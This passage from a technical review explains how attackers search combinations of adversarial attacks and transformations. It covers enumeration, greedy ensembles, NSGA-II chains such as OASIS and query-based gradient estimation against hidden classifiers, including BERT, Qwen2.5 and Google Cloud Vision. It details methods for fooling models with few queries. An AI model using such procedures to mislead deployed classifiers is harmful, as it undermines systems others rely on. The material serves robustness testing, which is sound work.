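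Transfer can also fail almost entirely. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attacked code models by renaming a variable or inserting an unused one, and found no significant evidence that their examples transferred between models trained on the same data. For images, the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) concludes that examples from flat optima, where small changes to the image hardly affect the loss, tend to transfer better. An attacker may therefore do better with a slightly lower, flatter optimum on the surrogate than with the highest one. If the query budget allows, testing several of the leading combinations on the target is a more direct safeguard.

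### A learned search can get stuck too

Suppose the attacker in the four-operation example learns a set of probabilities instead of working through a list. Each trial draws two operations independently from the same probabilities, and a repeated operation counts only once. The attacker then adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected loss.

With probability 0.8 on a and 0.2 on b, the attacker draws a twice in 64% of trials, a and b in either order in 32%, and b twice in 4%. The expected loss is

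0.64 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.62.

To see whether a small adjustment helps, the attacker can fix one draw and average over the other:

- a earns 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.62
- b earns 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62
- c earns 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.596
- d earns 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56

Moving a little weight to c or d lowers the expected loss, because c or d is then almost always paired with a or b. The gradient pushes the weight back, so the attacker never reaches cd. An even split between c and d would give an expected loss of 0.675 and fool the model in half of all trials. But as the attacker moves weight towards that split, the expected loss first falls and doesn't return to 0.62 until about 60% of the weight has moved.

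This trap depends on drawing the operations independently. If the attacker instead learned a separate probability for each pair, moving any probability from ab to cd would raise the expected loss. However, the number of probabilities can grow quickly, from six for pairs of four operations to 32,768 for sequences of five steps with eight possible operations at each step. A network can represent these probabilities more compactly, but this may again make some good combinations hard to reach.

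### Restarts and forced exploration

One remedy is to restart the search from different pairs. Suppose the search always makes the single replacement that raises the loss most. From ac, ad, bc or bd, it reaches cd in one step. It gets stuck only if it starts at ab, so a random starting pair succeeds five times in six. With two independent random starts, at least one succeeds about 97% of the time.

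The starting point matters for the learned probabilities as well. If the attacker gives each of the four operations a probability of 0.25 and follows the exact gradient, the weight ends up on c and d. If the attacker estimates the gradient from only a few samples, chance early in the search could still shift the weight towards a and b. Restarts are less useful when few starting points lead to the best combination. If only 1% do, the attacker needs about 300 starts for a 95% chance of finding it.

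Forced exploration sets aside some trials for choices that have low probability under the learned rule. Suppose the attacker replaces 20% of individual draws with a uniform pick from the four operations. Starting from the trapped probabilities, c and d each come up 5% of the time, so a trial contains both with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005, or once in 200 trials. Making both draws uniform in 20% of trials works better. The pair cd then appears with probability 0.2 × 2/16 = 0.025, or once in 40 trials. The attacker can stop as soon as the pair appears, without waiting for the probabilities to adapt.

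Both remedies ensure that the search will eventually find cd, but not that it will do so quickly. In this small example, listing all six pairs still takes less computation than waiting for exploration to find the right one. In a large attack space, exploration can amount to ordinary random search over most of the possible combinations.

### The cost of a longer list

The simplest way to avoid these traps is to list every combination, but the number of trials rises quickly. Trying five values for each of the three settings that Barbany Mayor added to rotation and shift multiplies the 775-point grid by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, giving 96,875 trials per image.

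For 10,000 test images, this increases the number of model runs from 7.75 million to about 969 million. On hardware that processes 10,000 small images per second, the original grid takes 13 minutes and the larger one takes 27 hours. A tester could run the larger grid once for a small model, but running it at every step of training would take too long. Using ten values for each new setting instead of five would raise the time to nine days.

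Greater precision also requires more computation as the number of settings grows. Wang and colleagues show that GeoRobust may need a number of iterations proportional to (K/ε)^n to come within ε of the worst loss, where n is the number of settings and K limits how fast the loss can change. Halving ε can multiply the number of iterations by 8 with three settings and by 64 with six. This is a worst-case limit, but it shows that choosing the order of trials more cleverly doesn't remove the exponential growth.

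Yefet and colleagues make a similar argument about code. Renaming variables and adding dead code produces exponentially many equivalent programs. They think trying them all would take too much computation, so they follow the gradient instead. The argument is strongest when the attacker may change many things at once. With 50,000 possible names, renaming all three variables in a function allows about 125 trillion choices. But their own attack renamed only one variable, which would leave 150,000 choices for the same function. That is still a lot to try for each input, but the number of choices grows only in proportion to the vocabulary.

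Following the gradient did help when they gave each method the same number of trials. Against code2vec, another model that predicts function names, it changed 94% of correct predictions, while random names changed 66%. Against a model that chooses which variable belongs in a gap, the figures were 42% and 4%. In that attack, a name could be any string of characters, so random search had far more useless names to try. Yefet and colleagues note that the gradient method's steps aren't guaranteed to succeed, and that they couldn't use the method to swap statements because that operation isn't differentiable.

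Even a short list of transformations can be expensive to test on AI agents. Zhu and colleagues estimated that testing 21 transformations on every task in their benchmark would cost about $24,000 for one model. There are 21 × 20 = 420 ordered pairs of different transformations, so testing every pair at the same rate would cost about $480,000.

### Enumerating the sequence and filling the slots by gradient

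Ramakrishnan and colleagues divided the problem between enumeration and gradient search. Enumeration handles the discrete choice of transformations, and the gradient helps choose the words to insert. For example, a transformation might add a print statement but leave its text open. The result is a sketch, a program with open slots. For an attack with k transformations, the algorithm works as follows:

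1. Record the original program as the best candidate so far.
2. Apply the next sequence of k transformations to the original program, leaving the slots open.
3. Use the gradient to choose words for the slots that should raise the loss.
4. If the completed program has a higher loss than the best candidate, record it instead.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no sequences remain.

In step 3, the attacker places temporary markers in the slots and uses the gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would increase the loss. The attacker then fills each slot with the word that has the largest estimated increase. This takes one gradient step, whereas trying every word would take thousands of runs per slot.

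They tested sequences of one and five transformations. Eight transformations give eight sequences of length one and 8^5 = 32,768 of length five. For the longer attack, they sampled ten sequences at random. For comparison, they also filled the slots with random words. Normally trained models had these F1 scores on one of the two Java datasets.

| Attack | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 41.4 |
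| One transformation, random words | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| One transformation, words chosen by gradient | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| Five transformations, random words | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| Five transformations, words chosen by gradient | 11.5 | 15.5 |

Longer sequences of transformations did more damage with either way of choosing words, and choosing words by gradient did more damage at either sequence length. On all four Java and Python datasets, five transformations with gradient-chosen words left normally trained models with scores between 9.8 and 18.2. These were small research models from 2020, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the same split between choosing a sequence of transformations and using gradients to choose the words would apply to any model that supplies gradients.

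The enumeration half can miss the optimum because it covers so little of the list. For code2seq, preparing and testing ten sequences for each of 20,000 functions took a little over three hours. At that rate, all 32,768 sequences would take about 14 months. To check whether more samples would help, Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked a seq2seq model they had trained to resist single transformations. Ten sequences reduced its score from 37.8 to 29.7, 20 to 28.5, and 50 to 27.4. They concluded that the attack had saturated.

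Because the improvement is slowing, another ten random sequences would probably add little, but a rare sequence could still do much more damage. If one sequence in a thousand is exceptionally harmful, 50 random picks will miss them all 95% of the time. Many of the 32,768 sequences may be near-duplicates, since ignoring order leaves only 792 different selections. But the location of each transformation is also random, such as which variable is renamed, so running every sequence once would still leave many possible programs untested.

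The gradient half can miss the optimum because it estimates the effect of a small change, while replacing a word is a large one. Suppose the gradient predicts that "count" will raise the loss by 0.5 and "index" by 0.4. The attack chooses "count" without running the model on "index", which may raise the loss more. The gradient half also estimates the effect of filling each slot while the other slots still contain markers, so it can miss two words that are harmful only together.

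In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to improve how an attack chooses where to change a program. They represented each possible place as a number between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning "change this place", and treated the choice of words similarly. They could then follow the gradient for both choices and sample an actual program from the result. They measured the share of the model's correct predictions of words in function names that the attack made wrong.

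| Method | One place | Up to five places |
|---|---|---|
| Random places, as in Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Places and words optimised together | 23.32% | 41.95% |
| Places and words optimised alternately | 23.16% | 43.53% |
| Together, with a smoothed loss | 23.95% | 48.70% |
| Alternately, with a smoothed loss | 30.25% | 51.68% |

Choosing the places by gradient found stronger attacks than picking them at random, so the earlier method had missed better options. But Srikant and colleagues also report that optimising places and words together gets stuck in poor local optima. They therefore alternated between the two, improving the places with the words fixed, then the words with the places fixed. On its own, this made no real difference with one place and added less than two percentage points with five. It helped more when they also smoothed the loss by averaging it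 over ten slightly different versions of the choices, which evens out small bumps that could stop the search.

These improvements took more computation. Alternating roughly doubles the work of each iteration, and averaging over ten versions multiplies the number of loss evaluations by ten. Srikant and colleagues found that extra iterations didn't improve the earlier attack, so more gradient steps alone wouldn't have closed the gap. They didn't test whether using the same computation to try additional random places would have closed it.

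## Evolutionary search over combinations of attacks

Evolutionary search is useful when there are too many combinations to try. The tester keeps the hand-made list of building blocks but tests only a sample of the ways to combine them, then makes new combinations from parts of the best ones. The search needs only a score for each combination, so the tester doesn't need gradients or have to train a network. As in other learned searches, earlier results influence what it tries next, but it carries forward only a set of good combinations, which the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) calls a population of candidate attacks. The building blocks can be transformations, but researchers have often used whole attacks, each with its own way of finding a perturbation.

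### How NSGA-II works

NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002, is a common choice for this kind of search. It works as follows:

1. Create a population of random combinations and score each one.
2. Select parents by repeatedly drawing two combinations at random and keeping the better one.
3. Cross pairs of parents, so that each new combination takes some parts from one parent and some from the other.
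4. Mutate some of the new combinations at random, for example by replacing one operation.
5. Score the new combinations, then keep the best of the old and new ones together as the next population.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of generations.

Crossover needs some care when order matters and no operation may appear twice. Suppose one parent is rotation, hue, blur and the other is blur, shift, rotation. The child can take rotation from the first parent, then add the operations it lacks from the second parent in order, which gives rotation, blur, shift. A mutation might swap the last two operations or replace blur with contrast.

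The word "better" in steps 2 and 5 is harder to define when the tester has two goals, such as fooling the model often and using little computation. Take four invented combinations:

| Combination | Success rate | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 800 |
| B | 55% | 300 |
| C | 50% | 400 |
| D | 40% | 100 |

B beats C on both goals, so there is no reason to keep C. None of the other three beats another on both goals, so they form the Pareto front, the set of combinations that can't improve on one goal without losing on the other. NSGA-II ranks this front first, sets it aside, finds the front among the remaining combinations, and so on. It fills the next population from the highest-ranked fronts down. If only part of a front fits, it takes the combinations whose scores differ most from their neighbours' scores. When the search ends, the tester still has to choose one combination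 from the front.

Crossover can reach combinations that a search making one change at a time can miss. In the earlier example with four operations, such a search stopped at ab and never reached cd. Crossover can produce cd in one step from the pairs cb and da, by taking c from the first and d from the second. However, both pairs score lower than ab, so this works only if they stay in the population long enough to become parents.

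### Running attacks in series

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses NSGA-II to build sequences of existing attacks on image classifiers. Each attack in a sequence starts from the image that the previous one produced. The search chooses an attack for each place in the sequence, along with its maximum strength and number of steps, each of which has eight possible values. The full pool has 32 entries, including one that does nothing, but the search uses only part of it at a time. For the most common kind of pixel noise, it uses six attacks and the do-nothing option, which gives 7 × 8 × 8 = 448 choices per place and about 90 million sequences of three.

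Mao and colleagues scored each sequence of attacks on the model's accuracy after the attacks and the number of gradients computed. They clipped or rescaled the noise between attacks to keep it from building up past the permitted limit.

Running attacks in series can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than running them separately. In one example, a classifier was 90% accurate on unchanged images. The better of two attacks, one spatial and one based on a single gradient step, reduced its accuracy to 65%. Running both separately and keeping whichever worked reduced accuracy to 56%, while applying the spatial attack and then the gradient step reduced it to 30%. Part of this gain comes from a larger attack space, because the series can produce images that are both moved and covered in noise, which neither attack can do alone.

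When the total noise had a fixed limit, the gain was mostly in speed. One sequence found on CIFAR-10 used 800 gradient computations per image, compared with 4,850 for AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks. On a typical defended model it left 49.18% accuracy against AutoAttack's 49.25%. The difference was less than one percentage point on all seven CIFAR-10 defences tested, and about two points on ImageNet. The search itself took three days on one GPU, so it saves time only if testers reuse the sequence. Mao and colleagues found that reuse works, since a new search for each CIFAR-10 defence lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 points on average.

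The attacks appeared much stronger without a noise limit. Two defended classifiers that distinguish birds from bicycles kept at least 95% accuracy under each single attack tested, but fell to 7.9% and 4.0% under the sequences found by the search. However, one sequence found in this setting added artificial fog twice before adding noise. Some of the errors that such a sequence causes may be on pictures that people could no longer recognise either.

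Mao and colleagues also compared four search methods by how much accuracy the best sequence left a defended CIFAR-10 model.

| Search method | Accuracy left | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random sequences | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to propose sequences, and Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts which sequences will score well. Both took longer than NSGA-II and did worse, and Mao and colleagues report that both methods tended to fall into local optima. The comparison with random search is less informative because NSGA-II ran nine times as long. At the same rate, random search could have tried 900 sequences in that time, which might have narrowed the gap.

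### Running attacks side by side

A tester can also start every attack from the original input and count the model as fooled on that input if any attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does. An attack's contribution then depends on which inputs it succeeds on as well as how many.

Suppose attack A fools 60 of 100 images. Attack B fools 55, but A already fools 50 of those, so adding B brings the total to 65. Attack C fools only 20, but A missed 12 of those, so adding C to A instead brings the total to 72. Although C is much weaker than B, it is the better addition to A. This is called complementarity, and a tester who combines the strongest attacks will miss it.

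*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) proves that attacks run side by side have diminishing returns. Adding an attack to a list never gains more than adding it to a shorter part of that list, because the extra attacks in the longer list may already fool some of the same images. A greedy search, which keeps adding the attack with the largest gain per step of computation, therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same total number of steps. This guarantee applies to the model and images used to build the list.

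The greedy trap in the four-operation example can't arise here, because it needed two operations that were harmful only together. If two attacks run separately and both fail on an image, the pair fails too. Attacks run in series can succeed where each alone fails, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the sequences that Mao and colleagues built.

Greedy search can still fall short of the best list. For example, if attack A fools 30 images in each half of a set of 100, B fools all 50 in the first half, and C fools all 50 in the second, greedy search picks A first and reaches 80 with its second choice. B and C together would fool all 100.

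Liu and colleagues used the greedy method to build two lists of attacks from two defended CIFAR-10 models, then applied the lists unchanged to 45 leading defences. The lists matched or beat AutoAttack and the sequences from Mao and colleagues in all but one case, and in 29 cases they brought accuracy below the lowest figure previously reported. Building them also took less GPU time than the evolutionary search. Recombination may therefore be unnecessary for attacks that run side by side.

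In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) used a similar greedy method to search a much larger set of attack components. Their program chooses an attack, its settings and the loss it maximises. It can also attack an altered copy of the model, such as one without a layer that hides the gradient, and then check whether the resulting input fools the original model.

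The program first tries every such alteration with a default attack. It then searches for a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one on the images where the earlier attacks failed. For each position in the sequence, a statistical model proposes 64 candidates, which the program tests on 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one candidate remains. This takes 64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400 = 11,200 attacks on single images, whereas testing all 64 candidates on 10,000 images would take 640,000.

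On 10 of 24 defences, the program fooled the model on 3.0% to 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong and typically twice as fast. The gains were large on defences with unusual designs, but the two methods differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on five leading models that relied on better training against pixel noise.

Against one defence, the program chose an older, relatively weak attack. The defence included a detector that rejected suspicious images, and stronger attacks tended to set it off by making the model overconfident. The weaker attack avoided this and reduced accuracy to 3.07%, compared with 6.25% under AutoAttack. An expert's hand-made attack had already reduced accuracy to zero by moving gradually between the original and perturbed images, a technique that wasn't on the program's list. Yao and colleagues accept that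 people will still have to invent new techniques for the program to combine.

### When combinations vastly outnumber trials

*The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) used both enumeration and genetic search to find which image operations make pixel noise built on a surrogate model transfer best to other models. At each step, the attack applied each chosen operation separately to the image and followed the average gradient over the resulting versions. Applying the operations one after another instead lowered the average transfer rate from 88.9% to 26.1%, probably because it distorted the images too much.

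With averaging, order doesn't matter and each operation is either included or left out. Yun and colleagues collected 46 operations that hadn't featured in earlier transfer attacks and added two established methods. These 48 options have 2^48, or about 281 trillion, possible combinations, so they limited exhaustive testing to the 128 combinations of seven options, one of which bundled resizing, scaling and shifting. Adding an option usually helped or made no difference, but sharpening sometimes did harm, as did restyling the image after a Picasso self-portrait. The best combination included every option except the restyling.

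They then ran a genetic search on all 48 options with a population of 20 and only two generations. It selected parents in proportion to their transfer rates, so combinations with rates of 90%, 60% and 30% would have a 50%, 33% and 17% chance of being selected. In crossover, each child inherited the settings its parents shared, and the rest were set at random. Mutation then switched each option in or out with a probability of 10%.

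Yun and colleagues had checked these settings on the seven-option problem, where the search reached more than 99% of the best transfer rate. This test was easy because a starting population of 20 and two generations of 20 allow up to 60 evaluations, nearly half of the 128 combinations. The same number of evaluations covers only a tiny fraction of the combinations in the full problem.

The winning combination contained 33 options. It left out conversion to greyscale, which had the best average transfer rate (87.0%) of the operations paired individually with the standard bundle, but included the two with the worst rates, restyling (73.5%) and pasting in part of another image (54.0%). This odd selection may mean that scores from single pairings are a poor guide to what helps in a large combination, or that the search ended before it could separate good options from bad. Each option had a 55%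 chance of being included in each starting combination, so about 4% of those combinations would contain 33 or more options by chance. A comparison with sixty random combinations would have been useful.

The genetic winner transferred well. Its average success rate against models trained to resist pixel noise was 91.8%, compared with 85.3% for the enumerated winner and 82.5% for the best earlier attack. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the search had scored its candidates on many of the same target models. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that was not used in the search, the genetic winner reached 82.1%, the best earlier attack 81.3% and the enumerated winner 76.5%.

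It was also slow, taking about 40 seconds per image compared with 3.6 for the best combination found by enumeration, because it averaged over 165 versions of the image at every step. Sampling 30 of the 165 versions reduced the time to 5.5 seconds and kept roughly the same transfer rate, which suggests that many of the 33 options were probably redundant.

### Chains of text attacks

More recently, *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) applied NSGA-II to language, combining seven attacks that change a few words in a text to make a classifier mislabel it. The attacks use only the label the model outputs. They fool the model on different texts because they replace different words.

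OASIS chains three different attacks in a fixed order. The first attack gets the original text and a budget of 1,000 queries. If it fails, the next attack starts from the original text with the remaining queries. A result counts only if it changes at most 10% of the words and scores at least 0.9 for similarity in meaning. The chain therefore works like attacks run side by side, except that an attack that uses many queries can leave too few for those after it. The budget matters in practice. In *TextHoaxer*, which describes one of the seven attacks, Ye, Miao and colleagues criticise earlier label-only attacks for assuming unlimited queries.

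Chen and colleagues searched for a chain only once, on 100 short film reviews that a local copy of the language model BERT classified correctly. Their two goals were a high success rate and few changed words. They used a population of 30 for 10 generations, with a crossover probability of 0.85 and a mutation probability of 0.2. The final Pareto front contained 11 chains. They picked one using TOPSIS, which ranks chains by how close they are to an imaginary chain with the front's best score on both goals and how far they are from one with the worst scores.

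The winning chain ran HQAAttack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. HQAAttack starts from a changed text that already fools the model, then restores original words or improves their replacements to make the change smaller. VIWHard uses a local model to estimate which words matter, and TextHacker learns which words matter from the history of its own edits. Chen and colleagues reused this chain without further search on five other models and four other datasets. These were the success rates against a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, an open language model from 2024, on film-review sentences (SST-2) and on questions sorted into ten topics (Yahoo).

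| Attack | SST-2 | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS chain | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| Three strongest single attacks | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| Three attacks picked at random | 34.5% | 42.6% |
| Chain from random search | 41.2% | 28.1% |
| Chain with the best local success rate | 40.8% | 27.3% |
| HQAAttack alone | 37.5% | 55.8% |

The SST-2 results are consistent with the idea that attacks combine better when they succeed on different texts. The OASIS chain and the chain of strongest attacks both begin with HQAAttack. The OASIS chain adds VIWHard and TextHacker, which succeed only 17.7% and 18.7% of the time alone, and gains 4.5 points. The other chain adds TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, which succeed 29.2% and 23.9% of the time alone, but gains only 2.6 points. On the local reviews, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack had succeeded on many of the same texts as HQAAttack. However, the difference between the chains is only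 1.9 points on about a thousand sentences, so it could be partly chance.

The best argument for chaining attacks may be that nobody knows in advance which attack will suit a target. HQAAttack was the strongest single attack on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, but on Yahoo it fooled the version without fine-tuning only 18.7% of the time. LimeAttack fooled that version 49.4% of the time, and the OASIS chain 51.5%. The chain had the highest success rate in all 20 pairings of model and dataset, although sometimes by less than one percentage point.

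### Is listing every chain impractical?

Seven attacks form only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains of three, few enough to test them all. Chen and colleagues use an evolutionary search instead because, they say, testing every chain is impractical when each one requires real queries to the model. The search starts with 30 chains and can create 30 more in each of 10 generations, for up to 330 evaluations if it removes no duplicates. It could use fewer queries than testing all 210 chains if it removed enough duplicates.

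Testing all 210 chains would not have taken very long either. Testing one chain on 100 texts takes at most 100,000 queries, so testing all of them takes at most 21 million. The model runs locally, so there are no fees or rate limits. At 500 queries per second, 21 million queries would take about 12 hours.

A tester can also evaluate the whole list with far fewer queries. Liu and colleagues point out that a tester can run each attack once, record the results, and calculate from them how any list of attacks would have done. This suits OASIS because each attack starts from the original text. The tester would run all seven attacks on all 100 texts with the full budget and record their progress after each query. That takes at most 7 × 100 × 1,000 = 700,000 queries, a thirtieth of the number needed to test the chains one by one. The calculation is exact if the random seeds are fixed and no attack's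 behavior depends on the size of its budget.

The tester could use the saved queries to test more texts. With 100 texts, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the top chain out of 210 may have ranked first by chance. With 21 million queries, a tester using records could score every chain on 3,000 texts and reduce the standard error to 0.9 points.

Using more film reviews in the search might not have been enough. The chain with the highest success rate on the film reviews reached only 27.3% on Yahoo, about half the rate of the OASIS chain. Both chains that did badly on Yahoo begin with VIWHard, which has a 20.7% success rate there on its own. The film reviews average 18 words and the Yahoo texts 151, so VIWHard may have used up most of the budget on the longer texts before the other attacks could start. A search on short reviews can't reveal this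 problem, even if it tests every chain.

Enumeration can still be practical when the list of attacks is longer. Twenty attacks form 1,860,480 chains of five, but the tester could score them all from 20 sets of records. These records are not enough when attacks run in series, because each attack's starting point then depends on the attacks before it. The case for evolutionary search is therefore much stronger for the 90 million sequences that Mao and colleagues faced than for the 210 chains in OASIS.

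### A chain that does worse than its first attack

In the Yahoo results, HQAAttack alone succeeds on 55.8% of texts, but the chain of the three strongest attacks, which begins with HQAAttack, succeeds on only 49.5%. Under the rules of OASIS, the chain should succeed at least as often as HQAAttack alone, because the first attack in a chain has the original text and the full budget, just as it does alone, and later attacks run only if it fails.

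The stated settings don't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues report the same 1,000-query limit for single attacks and chains, and the OASIS chain has the same scores in both comparisons. They also average their results over three runs of 1,000 texts, so chance is unlikely to explain a 6.3-point difference.

The share of words changed shows a similar mismatch in the OASIS chain itself. HQAAttack alone changed 2.4% of the words on average in the texts where it succeeded. If it did the same at the start of the chain, the other two attacks contributed only the remaining 0.7 points of success. Even if they always changed the maximum of 10% of the words, the chain's average would be

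(55.8 × 2.4 + 0.7 × 10) / 56.5 = 2.5%.

The reported average is 4.4%. HQAAttack must therefore have behaved differently inside the chains, or one of the figures is wrong.

The software may have given each attack in a chain only part of the query budget. HQAAttack starts with too many changed words and uses its queries to reduce them, so a smaller budget would leave more words changed and push some texts over the 10% limit. That would explain both discrepancies, but it contradicts the published procedure. It should also have affected the Yelp reviews, which are nearly as long, yet the OASIS chain scored 64.2% on them against 61.3% for HQAAttack alone, with almost the same share of words changed. Another possibility is that the single attacks faced a different quality check on Yahoo.

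Until someone resolves this, the seven-point lead over the hand-made chain on Yahoo is weak evidence for evolutionary search. On the same model, the OASIS chain gained 0.7 points over HQAAttack alone on Yahoo, 0.8 on news articles, 2.9 on Yelp and 4.5 on SST-2. Running each of the seven attacks once on the Yahoo texts and recording every query would show what both chains should have scored.

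## Approximating gradients when the model is hidden

An evolutionary search makes random changes and keeps whatever scores well. An attacker who knew the gradient of the loss could instead make each change in a direction that raises the loss. A hidden model returns no gradient, but an attacker who sees its scores can estimate one by comparing the scores for slightly different inputs.

### Three estimators

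**Finite differences** measure the slope along one setting at a time. The attacker raises the setting by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and divides the difference in loss by 2h:

slope along setting i ≈ [L(s + h·e_i) − L(s − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here s is the vector of current settings, and adding h·e_i changes only setting i, by h. Suppose the attacker has rotated an image by 10 degrees and shifted it by 4 pixels. If the loss is 0.56 at 11 degrees and 0.50 at 9, the slope is 0.03 per degree. If the loss is 0.58 at 5 pixels and 0.48 at 3, the slope is 0.05 per pixel. The estimated gradient is therefore (0.03, 0.05), which takes four queries to compute.

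**Random-direction smoothing**, usually called natural evolution strategies (NES), changes all the settings at once:

gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × the sum over n pairs of [L(s + σu) − L(s − σu)] × u

Each u contains one random number per setting, drawn from a normal distribution, and σ controls how far the attacker moves. In the same example, suppose σ is 1. If the first direction is (1.2, −0.5), the loss rises by 0.03 × 1.2 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.011 per unit step. Multiplying by the direction gives (0.0132, −0.0055), which has the wrong sign for the shift. A second direction, (0.4, 1.5), gives (0.0348, 0.1305). The average of the two results is (0.0240, 0.0625), which is fairly close to (0.03, 0.05).

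With enough pairs, NES finds the gradient of the loss averaged over nearby settings, so a large σ smooths out small bumps in the loss. Some random steps land outside the permitted range, and Barbany Mayor, whose evolution strategy samples rotations and shifts in a similar way, redraws them.

Neither method can choose between operations, because that choice is discrete. The **score-function estimator** gets around this by giving each combination c a probability p(c) and estimating how the expected loss changes with those probabilities. *AdvFlow* (2020) gives the general formula:

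gradient of E[L(c)] = E[L(c) × gradient of log p(c)]

The attacker draws a combination, observes its loss, and multiplies the loss by the gradient of the log-probability of that draw. This works because the gradient of a combination's probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so an average over sampled combinations can replace a sum over all of them. Only the probabilities, which the attacker designs, have to be differentiable, so the method works even when the loss and the operations are not.

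Suppose each trial applies hue with probability p = 0.2 and rotation otherwise, and the losses are 0.9 for hue and 0.4 for rotation. Raising p increases the expected loss at a rate of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A trial that draws hue gives an estimate of 0.9 × 1/0.2 = 4.5, and one that draws rotation gives 0.4 × (−1/0.8) = −0.5. The expected estimate is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.5, which matches the true rate, but each trial has an 80% chance of giving an estimate with the wrong sign.

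A standard remedy is to subtract the average loss, here 0.5, from each observed loss. The two estimates become 2.0 and 0.125, which still average 0.5 but now both have the correct sign. Trying each operation once would have shown which was better in only two queries. The estimator is useful when there are too many combinations to try, and attacks such as *Learning to Transform Dynamically* also adjust probabilities over transformations. With text, estimated gradients have added little so far.

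NES is the special case where the attacker samples settings from a normal distribution centered on the current ones. The gradient of the log-probability is then u/σ, which gives the NES formula once the attacker pairs each direction with its opposite.

### Why the number of settings matters

Finite differences take two queries per setting. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) points out that a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels needs 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries for one gradient, and credits the observation to earlier work on the ZOO attack. Ten transformation settings need only 20 queries. With a budget of 1,000 queries, an attacker could take 50 steps on the ten settings but could make less than 0.2% of the queries needed for one pixel gradient.

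ZOO avoided calculating the full gradient by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which takes two queries per step. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *GenAttack* that this can converge slowly when there are many values to adjust. To speed this up, ZOO also reduced the number of values and tried the most important ones first.

NES lets the attacker choose the number of queries per step, but the estimate's accuracy still depends on the number of settings. For a loss that is close to linear, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(n / (n + d + 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of settings. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With ten pairs and ten settings, the cosine is about 0.69. With 25 pairs and the pixels of the 299 by 299 image as the settings, it is about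 0.01.

For an attacker with ten settings, finite differences work better than NES because 20 queries measure all ten slopes almost exactly. NES suits pixels because even a very rough estimate usually raises the loss a little, and the attacker can take thousands of rough steps with the queries needed for one exact gradient.

Having few settings reduces the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient but doesn't make the loss any smoother. Estimating a gradient for rotation and two shifts takes only six queries, but the gradient attack that Engstrom and colleagues ran on these settings took 200 steps. Estimating the gradients for every step would therefore take 1,200 queries, more than the 775 needed to search the whole grid. At best, the attacker would match the attack that used exact gradients, which was far less effective than the grid search.

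A wider step can help when the loss is bumpy. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at 0 degrees, 0.48 at 9, 0.50 at 10, 0.48 at 11 and 1.1 at 20. Around 10 degrees, queries at 9 and 11 give a slope of zero, while queries at 0 and 20 give (1.1 − 0.1)/20 = 0.05 per degree, which points towards the error at 20. But a wide step can also miss a narrow range of harmful angles. The attacker should keep the worst image seen, since the peak of a smoothed loss may not be an error.

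### Cutting the number of queries

Ilyas and colleagues used NES to attack Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 78% accuracy. For each image, they picked a wrong label at random and tried to make the model return it, which is harder than causing any error. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 5% of its full range. They estimated each gradient from 50 noisy copies of the image, moved every pixel value a small step according to the sign of its estimated gradient, and repeated.

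They also tested two kinds of more restricted access. When the model returned only its top label and that label's score, they started from an image of the target class and gradually blended in the original while keeping the target label on top. When the model returned only a label, they made up for the missing score by adding random noise to 50 copies of the image and counting how often the model still returned the target label.

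| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

With full scores, the median attack took about 231 steps and used around 2% of the queries that finite differences would need to estimate one gradient. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that one commercial service charged at the time, it would have cost about $28, compared with about $6,500 for the label-only attack.

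Ilyas and colleagues describe their method as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient estimation. They didn't compare the two directly, partly because ZOO measured the size of the noise differently, so the exact factor is uncertain. The method also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only some labels. Their noise made it classify a photograph of skiers as "dog".

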